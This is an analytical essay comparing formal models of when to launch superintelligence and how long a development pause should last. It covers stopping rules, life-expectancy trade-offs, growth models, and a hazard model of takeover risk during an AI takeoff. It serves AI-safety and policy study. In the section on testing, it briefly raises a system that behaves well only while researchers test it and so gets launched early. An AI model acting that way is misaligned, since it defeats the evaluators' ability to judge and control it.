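A halt shortens a developer's schedule only if the developer still has to meet a fixed date afterward. A company that has promised a customer a new model by December would face rising costs like the builder's. If a general halt moves every later date by the same number of months, nobody has to make up for lost time. Climate policy differs because its temperature limits are fixed, and those limits produced the steepest cost curves.

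If chips continue to improve during a halt, training the same model afterward will cost less, which lowers the cost of a longer halt. Safety research may also make the model less dangerous, although the gain from each further month is likely to shrink. That gain counts as a benefit of the halt, not a reduction in its cost. An estimate that combines costs and benefits can make the marginal cost of a halt seem to rise when only its marginal benefit has fallen.

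## Models of the best time to launch superintelligence

Waiting to launch superintelligence can make the launch safer, but people keep dying and other dangers continue in the meantime. Several models combine these effects in one formula to calculate the best launch date. The models use similar mathematics but include different harms of waiting, and their optimal delays range from none to many decades.

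### A stopping rule

Bostrom cites several earlier models of this trade-off. The simplest is *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Binder assumes that humanity can launch at any time $t$. With probability $p(t)$ the launch kills everyone, and otherwise humanity is safe and achieves its full potential. Until the launch, other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, could cause extinction at a hazard rate $h$. The only aim is to maximize the chance of the good outcome, which is

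$$e^{-ht}\,(1-p(t))$$

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule for when to stop waiting:

$$-p'(t) = h\,(1-p(t))$$

The left side is the yearly fall in the risk of the launch. The right side is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. Humanity should wait while the left side is larger. If the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a constant rate $r$, the best time to launch is when it reaches $p^*$, after a wait of $t^*$:

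$$p^* = \frac{h}{h+r}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0}{p^*}$$

The table uses a starting risk of 20 percent and a background hazard of 1 percent a year. Launching immediately would give an 80 percent chance of the good outcome.

| Rate at which risk falls | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year | None | 20% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 a year | 3.6 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
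| 0.1 a year | 7.9 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 1 a year | 3.0 years | 1.0% | 96.1% |

In this example, the best wait is short when progress is either slow or fast, and it never exceeds about eight years. At a rate of 0.05, the first year of waiting removes about 1 percentage point of launch risk but adds about 0.8 points of risk from other dangers, so the advantage of waiting soon disappears. Below a rate of 0.04, waiting has no advantage even at the start. At a rate of 1, launch risk falls by almost two thirds every year, so after three years there is hardly any left to remove.

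At a rate of 0.1, waiting stops being worthwhile mainly because its benefit shrinks, from 2 percentage points a year at the start to 0.9 by the best launch date. The loss from waiting rises only slightly over that time, from 0.8 to 0.9 points a year, because the safer the launch would be, the more is lost if extinction comes first.

Binder also concludes that humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the launch. If other dangers pose a constant hazard, extinction is certain for a humanity that never launches, so any chance of success is better than none. This would not follow if people could keep reducing those dangers towards zero.

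With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and risk falling at a rate of 0.1, the best time to launch under the rule is when the risk reaches about 1 percent. But a government that fears destruction in a war may face a much higher hazard, and if that hazard were 1 percent a year, it would launch when the risk reached 9 percent. Binder infers that publishing a safety technique could make the world less safe by tempting such a government to launch early. In the model, however, the government would launch even without the technique once the risk had fallen to 9 percent. The technique does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government in the meantime.

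The charity evaluator GiveWell published a similar model for the years 2015 to 2100. It assumed a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI, based on median estimates from a conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over 85 years, each year carries about 0.16 points of non-AI risk. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI from 5 percent to less than about 4.84 percent.

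### Counting only people alive today

Binder's model leaves out ordinary deaths because they don't affect whether humanity survives. Bostrom uses a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of existing people. By this standard, extinction is bad because everyone alive would die, and the loss of future generations doesn't count. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

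The 97 percent limit for launching now rather than never assumes that success would bring another 1,400 years of life on average. The limit would be 33 percent if superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, and 67 percent if it also made life twice as good.

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that people face a yearly hazard of death of $m_0 = 1/40$ before the launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful one. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches

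$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

This is Binder's formula with ordinary mortality in place of the extinction hazard. Subtracting the small term $m_1$ accounts for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait. The table gives the best waiting times. Safety progress of 10 percent a year means each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Safety progress per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
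|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31.4 years comes from the formula. Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years there, which seems to be a misprint.)

Long waits are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow but not negligible. If the risk were 99 percent and never fell, the best choice in the model would be never to launch.

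These waits are probably too short, even by Bostrom's own standard. A death rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a world of about 8.2 billion people. The actual number is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76 percent of the population. A constant rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the first few years, when most people alive today are still too young to be at much risk. A short delay should therefore be judged by the actual death rate. Suppose that rate rises to 0.9 percent over the next decade as today's population ages. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait is then nine or ten years instead of eight months. With a starting risk of 50 percent, a one-year wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, instead of the 1.2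 implied by the constant rate.

The best date also differs from person to person. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait under the formula is about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. People who are poor or ill have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so they too should prefer an earlier date. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would therefore bring the launch forward. Launch would be delayed if about 70 years counted as a full life, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and isolation, which superintelligence might cure.

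### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then changes the assumed value of a year of life. The table shows how this affects how long it is best to wait when the starting risk is 50 percent.

| Assumptions | No safety progress | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 3% discounting | Never launch | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
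| Discounting, later life twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Discounting, later life ten times as good | None | None | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |
| Discounting, twice as good, risk aversion | None | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years of life that people could expect after a successful launch count as only about 33, and the 40 years they could expect without superintelligence count as 18. An even chance of 33 years is worth less than 18, so without safety progress it is better never to launch. If life after the launch is twice as good, the 33 becomes 65 and launching is worthwhile again.

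Further improvements in the quality of life after launch have less and less effect on the best launch time, because a safer launch makes people more likely to reach that life, however good it is. As the value of life after launch approaches infinity, the formula becomes Binder's, with $h$ equal to the death rate plus the discount rate. Even in that limit, with safety progress of 10 percent a year, launching at once would be justified only if the risk were below about 34 percent.

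Risk aversion lengthens the wait. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this reluctance with a standard formula from health economics, in which doubling the amount of discounted, quality-adjusted life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. Even so, the risk that remains at the best launch date can be large. In the last row of the table, it is about 48 percent with safety progress of 1 percent a year, 21 percent with progress of 10 percent, and 4 percent with progress of 50 percent.

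If safety progress is fast, at 50 percent a year, the best wait is between about three and four years, and value judgements hardly affect it. When progress is slow, different value judgements can change the best choice from launching at once to waiting for decades or never launching. Only evidence that safety research is progressing quickly would therefore settle much of the disagreement among people who accept the person-affecting standard.

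### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after someone builds AGI. In one set of scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. About 52 percent of the initial risk remains after 1.3 years, and about 40 percent after 6.3 years.

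The table shows the best pause between having the system and launching it. The starting risk is the risk of launching today, and it falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. All scenarios include discounting, better lives and risk aversion.

| Years until AGI exists | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
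| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Most of these pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumes safety progress slows down. The recommendation to pause for months or a few years therefore largely follows from the assumption about how long fast progress lasts. If the phase of 25 percent progress lasted three years instead of one, the best pause in the first row with a starting risk of 50 percent would be 3.3 years instead of 1.3.

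Bostrom also lets the decision-maker bring AGI forward. If AGI would otherwise arrive in five years and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would have arrived by default. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It saves lives because a year of research before AGI removes only 5 percent of the risk, while the first months after AGI is built remove much more. But with a starting risk of 80 percent, speeding up no longer helps, and the best launch date is 2.2 years after AGI's default arrival.

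The case for speeding up depends on safety progress becoming fast as soon as the system exists, however little preparation came before. If researchers need those five years to develop the tests and tools that make later progress fast, rushing would slow that progress. In the model, halting training today also has little benefit, because it prolongs a period in which safety work removes only 5 percent of the risk a year.

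The best length for a pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. If near-AGI systems doubled the death rate, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce, the pause in the first row with a 20 percent starting risk would shrink from 1.3 years to about 6.6 months. If medicine cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the pause with a 50 percent starting risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and to almost 15 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent. Bostrom says that if people became confident of a 90 percent reduction in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

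### Letting tests set the date

So far the decision-maker has known the risk and picked a date in advance. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Bostrom assumes seven equally likely starting risks, from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has removed another 20 percent of the remaining risk, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk.

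After each test, the decision-maker updates the probabilities. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5 or 80 percent when the test takes place. A system with the lower risk passes 95 percent of the time, and one with the higher risk passes 20 percent of the time. Ignoring the safety work between tests, the odds in favour of the lower risk are 4.75 to 1 after one pass and about 23 to 1 after two. A computer program works backwards from a distant date to find whether launching or waiting is better at every moment and for every set of probabilities.

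The result is a policy that bases the launch date on test results. If the system exists today and safety progress follows the schedule above, the decision-maker following this policy launches a system with a true starting risk of 1 percent after 1.4 years on average, and one with a starting risk of 99 percent after 8.9 years. Without tests, the decision-maker would launch every system after 3.9 years.

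Testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In this scenario, Bostrom finds that it lengthens the wait to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If safety research in the third phase removes 10 percent of the risk a year instead of 5, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Testing is still better overall because safe systems are launched sooner.

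The gains are small, ranging from 0.06 to 3.6 percent of expected value across eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this partly to the tests being infrequent and not very sensitive. They are better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. A system that behaved well only when researchers were testing it would pass more often than the model assumes, and a decision-maker following the policy would launch it too early. The policy also requires the decision-maker to keep waiting after a bad result.

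### Running a risky AI for economic growth

The economist Chad Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, counts a different benefit of AI. Society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate $g$, but the AI has a chance $\delta$ of causing extinction in each year that it runs. Jones asks how long society should run it before switching it off for good. In the simplest version, running it for $T$ years multiplies consumption by $e^{gT}$ and leaves a survival probability of $e^{-\delta T}$. If $u(c)$ is the value of a year of life at consumption $c$, society should choose $T$ to maximize

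$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

The best time to stop is when

$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer, because extra consumption then adds less to their well-being, while death still takes away all of it. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent a year, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

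How soon that happens depends on the curvature of $u$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Curvature | Years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each doubling adds the same value) | 40 | 55 times today's | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 98% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, the right side of the formula is only 5, and society should never switch the AI on. At a curvature of 2, no amount of consumption can make a year of life more than a sixth better than it is now, so even infinite growth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most about 14 percent. At a curvature of 1, infinite growth would justify any risk short of certainty.

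Longer lives change the result because they are measured in the same units as the danger. If AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and people discount their own future at 1 percent a year, the extra years alone justify a one-off risk of up to 25 percent. Bostrom's limit of 97 percent is higher because it assumes a 35-fold increase in remaining life expectancy and no discounting.

Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in two ways. The first extension assumes that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without the AI, which makes the AI less valuable. With a curvature very close to 1, growth of 10 percent with the AI and a risk of 1 percent, this shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15.

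The second was to let society pause before switching the AI on. Houlden assumed that AI would bring growth of 30 percent a year and that a six-month pause would cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good, because it postponed the growth. It helped only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9 percent. The losses were around 0.4 percent of the value of the future, and the largest gain was 3.27 percent. Someone who thought the favourable and unfavourable assumptions equally plausible might therefore still choose to pause.

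Houlden also calculated the best length of pause when the yearly risk keeps falling. If it falls at a rate of 0.1, a five-year pause lowers it from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. The original table showed that a pause was worthwhile only with fast safety progress and either low curvature or a low discount rate. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction saying that the code had found local optima instead of global ones, and that new code showed some pause was best in more cases. The post still contains the old table, so citing it as evidence against pausing without checking the correction could mislead readers.

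A local search over pause lengths stops when slightly shorter or longer pauses are no better, even if a much longer pause would be. This can happen in Jones's simple model. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 2 percent a year, the AI is not worth running. If the risk falls at a rate of 0.1 a year, it takes about 1.8 years to drop below 1.67 percent, the level at which the AI becomes worthwhile. A one-year pause therefore brings no benefit, and a search that started from no pause and tried slightly longer ones would stop without finding any improvement.

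### An objection to the 97 percent limit

Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter on LessWrong, the online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, used this to restate the result. In the commenter's example, killing 97 percent of people now would let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. That averages 42 years per person, compared with 40 if nobody does anything, so the killing ranks higher in the model, even though almost everyone would find it monstrous.

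The commenter added that a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is even worse than killing 97 percent of people, for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3 percent could rebuild. Someone who would refuse to kill 97 percent of people should therefore also refuse to take that chance.

Bostrom replied that the 97 percent limit shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that the later models include some factors the first omits. He also argued that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes.

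The reply answers the charge that the paper endorses a 97 percent risk, but the commenter's argument also applies to the later models. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32 percent. The model treats a 32 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 32 percent of people. The difference between killing and allowing a risk may explain why the lottery seems worse, but it doesn't explain why the end of humanity should count as no more than the sum of individual deaths.

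The same commenter worried that the models would postpone the launch forever, because someone who repeated the calculation a year later would again be told to wait. The basic model avoids this problem because it recommends launching once the risk falls to a fixed level, and each year of safety work brings the risk closer to that level. After one year, a recommended wait of three years becomes two.

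Another objection is that the models give a failed launch a value of zero, when some failures could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to enslave everyone else. If failure were as bad as success is good, the 97 percent limit would fall to about 49 percent.

### Whose interests count

Other critics argued that the ethical standard determines the answer before the calculation begins. They said that if only living people matter and only AI can greatly extend their lives, it follows that they should accept a huge risk to get it. One critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Critics also said that real people want their children to flourish and the world to continue, which a count of their own life-years leaves out.

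Bostrom replied that the person-affecting standard should not be endorsed all things considered, but that its implications are worth working out separately because it may be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, and that governments in practice come closer to serving current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

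That answer is persuasive, because even a modest concern for the future can change the launch date considerably. The commenter who restated the 97 percent limit tested this by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, accepting that loss lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 percent. The loss in life expectancy is small compared with the gain in safety because life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum.

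Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), uses the opposite standard and counts everyone who might ever live. He now summarizes its result as showing that even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. The reason is that the future could be very long. If civilization could last a billion years after a safe launch, with each year equally valuable, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would save about a hundredth of it, as much as a delay of about ten million years would lose.

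By this standard, the main downside of a delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, so Binder's rule applies again. The table compares the two standards, assuming safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

| Interests counted | Best wait, starting risk 20% | Best wait, starting risk 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today (Bostrom's basic model) | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
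| All generations, other extinction hazard 1% a year | 7.9 years | 16.6 years | 9% |
| All generations, other hazard 0.1% a year | 29 years | 38 years | 0.9% |
| All generations, other hazard 0.01% a year | 51 years | 59 years | 0.1% |

Counting future generations lengthens the wait by decades only if other dangers are small. If they are large, the waits under the two standards are closer in length, since a civilization that may not survive the century gains less by waiting. The comparison also assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk in every year of the wait. If that progress stopped after ten years, waiting longer would gain nothing under either standard.

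## How much safety each further month of a pause buys

Binder's and Bostrom's models take the speed of safety progress as given. Gan derives it from the computing power used for safety research, and arrives at a formula for the value of one more month of a pause, which can be negative.

### From computing power to danger

Gan's model covers the period Gan calls the takeoff, which begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, written $F$, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

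A developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research raises $F$, and it speeds up as the developer's own models get better at doing it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, $S$, which lowers the danger of the current model and all later ones. Every increase of about 0.69 in $S$ halves the danger. The hazard rate at any moment is

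$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $h(F)$ is the state hazard per month of having a model with capability $F$, $k(F)$ is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and $\dot F$ is the speed of progress.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any safety knowledge the current model has a state hazard of 0.02 a month and the pace of development adds a step hazard of 0.03, for a total of 0.05. If researchers have halved both hazards twice, the total is 0.0125. A pause then removes the step hazard and leaves 0.005 a month, which keeps falling if safety research continues.

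### Why slowing down can add danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) studied how the speed of technological progress affects the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, the risk from each level is its hazard multiplied by the time spent there, so halving the speed of progress doubles the risk from every level that people pass through.

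Slowing down leaves step hazard unchanged, as in Gan's comparison with climbing a mountain. Suppose a developer crosses a range of capability in 12 months, with a state hazard of 0.005 a month and a step hazard of 0.12 for the whole range. The total hazard is $0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18$. At half the speed, the crossing takes 24 months, so the accumulated state hazard doubles to 0.12 and the total rises to 0.24.

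This result requires the monthly step hazard to be proportional to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also let it vary with speed raised to a power $\zeta$, which makes the total step hazard proportional to $\dot F^{\,\zeta-1}$. Gan assumes that $\zeta$ is 1, so speed doesn't affect the total. If $\zeta$ is 2, perhaps because running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, halving the speed halves the total step hazard. In the example, it falls to 0.06, and the drop exactly offsets the extra state hazard. If $\zeta$ is below 1, slowing down raises the total step hazard too.

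Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that people who care about humanity's survival should often welcome faster technological progress. They add that a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their illustration, where the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent, jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the 0.1 percent hazard to match a figure other economists often cite, so the 0.7-point estimate is no better established than that figure.

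Their conclusion is about speeding up all technology together, and they give an example in which it fails. If safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast other technology advances, faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero. A training halt during which safety research continues is closer to this example, because it slows the dangerous technology more than the safeguards. Such a halt still prolongs exposure to state hazard, but the research may reduce risk by more than this exposure adds.

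### The value of a month

Gan compares the two with a simple formula. Let $m$ be the safety knowledge that a month of the pause adds, $A$ the cumulative hazard still ahead, and $w$ the monthly hazard of the current model while everyone waits. A month of pause then saves about

$$v = mA - w$$

The knowledge removes a fraction $m$ of all future hazard, and waiting adds $w$. This is the same comparison as in Binder's stopping rule, but here the benefit depends on how much research is done during the pause.

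The formula gives the value of a short pause. A pause of $\delta$ months reduces cumulative hazard by

$$v \times \frac{1-e^{-m\delta}}{m}$$

Each later month of a pause reduces risk by less than the one before, because the hazard is already lower. But the danger of waiting falls at the same rate, so if the first month is worth having, every further month is too. Only something outside the formula, such as a rival or impatient customers, can make the pause too long.

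The formula assumes that $m$ stays constant during the pause. If researchers ran out of useful things to learn from the existing models, as Bostrom expects them to, $m$ would fall and the pause could become harmful. The formula also assumes that development later resumes along the same path at the same speed.

### A pause that cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent

Gan takes the main numbers from Lifland and colleagues, who suppose that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. They suppose the risk would fall to around 40 percent if outside assessors estimated the danger from each company and the government capped that danger. They also assume there are three leading companies and estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

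These numbers are estimates based on judgment. Lifland and colleagues offer the risk figures "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Gan also cites much lower figures, including the 5 to 10 percent risk given by the median AI researcher in surveys.

Gan represents Lifland and colleagues' system of assessors and caps as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual 5 percent of computing power. Gan then calculates how productive safety research must be for this pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and finds that $m$ is about 0.086, so each month removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Lifland and colleagues did not say that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 percent. The model assumes this fall, so it provides no evidence that a real pause would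 achieve it, but it can show how the benefit would be spread over the 12 months.

A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The first model's state hazard is only 0.00235 a month, so the value of a month at the start is

$$v = 0.0861 \times 1.386 - 0.00235 \approx 0.117$$

Because each further month has less effect, a 12-month pause reduces the cumulative hazard by as much as about 7.5 months at this initial value would. The reduction is about 0.875, which leaves a cumulative hazard of 0.511 and a risk of 40 percent. The table applies the same formula to each quarter of the pause.

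| Months of the pause | Cumulative hazard saved | Risk if the pause ends here | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.309 | 65.9% | 9.1 points |
| 4–6 | 0.239 | 56.7% | 9.2 points |
| 7–9 | 0.185 | 48.0% | 8.8 points |
| 10–12 | 0.143 | 40.0% | 8.0 points |

### Why the answer depends on the unit

The first six months of the pause lower the probability of catastrophe by about 18 percentage points, and the next six lower it by about 17. These reductions are nearly equal even though the second six months reduce cumulative hazard by 40 percent less than the first, about 0.33 compared with about 0.55.

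Each reduction in cumulative hazard multiplies the chance of survival, which is 25 percent without a pause. Cutting the hazard by 0.55 multiplies that chance by 1.73, raising it to 43 percent. Cutting the hazard by another 0.33 multiplies the chance by only 1.39, but because the chance is already 43 percent, this raises it to 60 percent.

When the danger is very high, part of the safety gained early in a pause is wasted because it prevents one catastrophe in a world where another would still happen. Later months waste less. In this scenario, the monthly reduction in the probability of catastrophe grows slightly for the first three and a half months and then shrinks.

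Someone deciding how long to pause should use the probability of catastrophe, since the aim is to avoid one. Cumulative hazard is convenient for calculation, but a claim that a pause has diminishing returns can mislead if it refers only to hazard.

The nearly constant returns also depend on the high starting risk. Suppose the starting risk is 25 percent and the pause cuts the hazard in the same proportion. The first six months then lower the risk by 9 points and the next six by about 6. By the same formula, whenever the starting risk is below about 64 percent, each day of the pause lowers the risk by less than the day before. People who think AI is less dangerous should therefore expect a pause to bring less benefit overall, and the benefit of each further month to shrink faster.

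When safety research is less productive, the reduction in risk is spread more evenly over the pause. If research is half as productive as Gan assumes and the starting risk is still 75 percent, a 12-month pause lowers the risk to about 57 percent. Each half of the pause accounts for about 9 percentage points of that reduction.

### When a pause comes too late

The value of a month also depends on when the pause begins. In Gan's scenario, capability rises slowly for about a year and then very quickly, so three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The next table uses Gan's formulas to show the value of a month at different points in the takeoff, with safety research at its usual level.

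| Start of the pause | Hazard still ahead | Monthly hazard while waiting | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 16 | 0.914 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value reaches zero at month 15.9 of AI development. Stopping after that makes a catastrophe more likely, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The months refer to the stage of development, not the length of a pause, so a pause that began at month 0 could last much longer than 16 months and still be reducing the risk.

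The turning point comes at month 16.7 if the developer moves its computing power from capability research to safety research during the pause, which makes learning about 2.2 times as fast. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers instead, learning continues at half the usual speed and the turning point comes at month 14.8.

These dates also hold only if a pause leaves the dangerous model running. If a government could make developers switch it off, $w$ would be lower, and a late pause might still be worthwhile.

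### When it is better to wait

If earlier months are worth more, a pause should begin as soon as the takeoff does. But Lifland and colleagues prefer to slow down late. They object to fixed limits on research computing because most of the time these limits add comes while AI is still relatively weak. They argue that going too fast is more dangerous later, when smarter AIs can also help with safety research.

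Gan tests this argument with a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. A later start could be better if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or if early knowledge loses some of its value when new models arrive. The table shows the best time to start the pause in each case. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent.

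| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
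| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Even when research productivity triples, waiting doesn't help unless knowledge also fades. Most of the capability gains come at the very end, so a developer would have to wait until AI was already dangerous to benefit much from more productive research. By month 9.2, capability has covered only 18 percent of its range, and research is about 22 percent more productive than at the start.

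In the last case, waiting reduces the risk by another 3 points. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best time to start moves to month 26 and the advantage grows to about 6 points. Gan also finds that late delay is more valuable if the danger continues after the takeoff, a possibility the main scenario excludes.

Lifland and colleagues could therefore be right, but acting on their argument is risky because a government would have to recognise the middle of a takeoff without knowing how long the takeoff would last. Starting the pause at once would give up a few points of safety in the cases that favour waiting, whereas waiting a few months too long could make the pause harmful.

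### What the computing power does in the meantime

In another set of simulations, Gan lets computing power keep growing during the pause and compares several policies that each use a year of the lead over rivals. A pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research lowers the risk by about 55 points. A pause that gives all computing power to customers lowers it by only about 12. The stopgap that Lifland and colleagues propose is the second kind, although they would like to include safety research if regulators could tell it apart from capability research. The difference between these two results depends on Gan's assumptions about productivity.

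Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. The developer has more chips when it resumes, so it spends less time at each dangerous level. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8.

This would make an overhang of chips an advantage. But the result requires step hazard to be merely proportional to speed, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case of $\zeta = 1$. If $\zeta$ is greater than 1, the faster progress after a pause makes the steps more dangerous and could cancel the benefit. Since nobody knows $\zeta$, the result is weak support for a pause in which we learn nothing.

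### Promising both safety and speed

Gan asks how productive safety research must be for a government to guarantee both that the monthly hazard never exceeds some ceiling and that AI development never falls too far behind schedule.

In the scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so the takeoff can last at most 30 months. The calculation has four steps:

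1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing a hazard by a factor of 57 takes $\ln 57 \approx 4.05$ units of safety knowledge.
3. If all computing power went into safety research, researchers would add about 0.236 units a month, so they would need at least 17.2 months.
4. They have 30 months, so the two promises are compatible only if research is at least $17.2/30$, or 57 percent, as productive as the scenario assumes.

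If productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed level, no policy can keep both promises. Even 57 percent may not be enough, because this calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 percent. The developer spends all its computing power on safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the original development schedule a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest continues to go into safety. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work between 57 and 69 percent.

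The plan relies heavily on early knowledge staying useful. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff, the required productivity rises from 69 to 107 percent of the assumed level. That level comes from an illustrative forecast, so no government can currently know whether it can make both promises.

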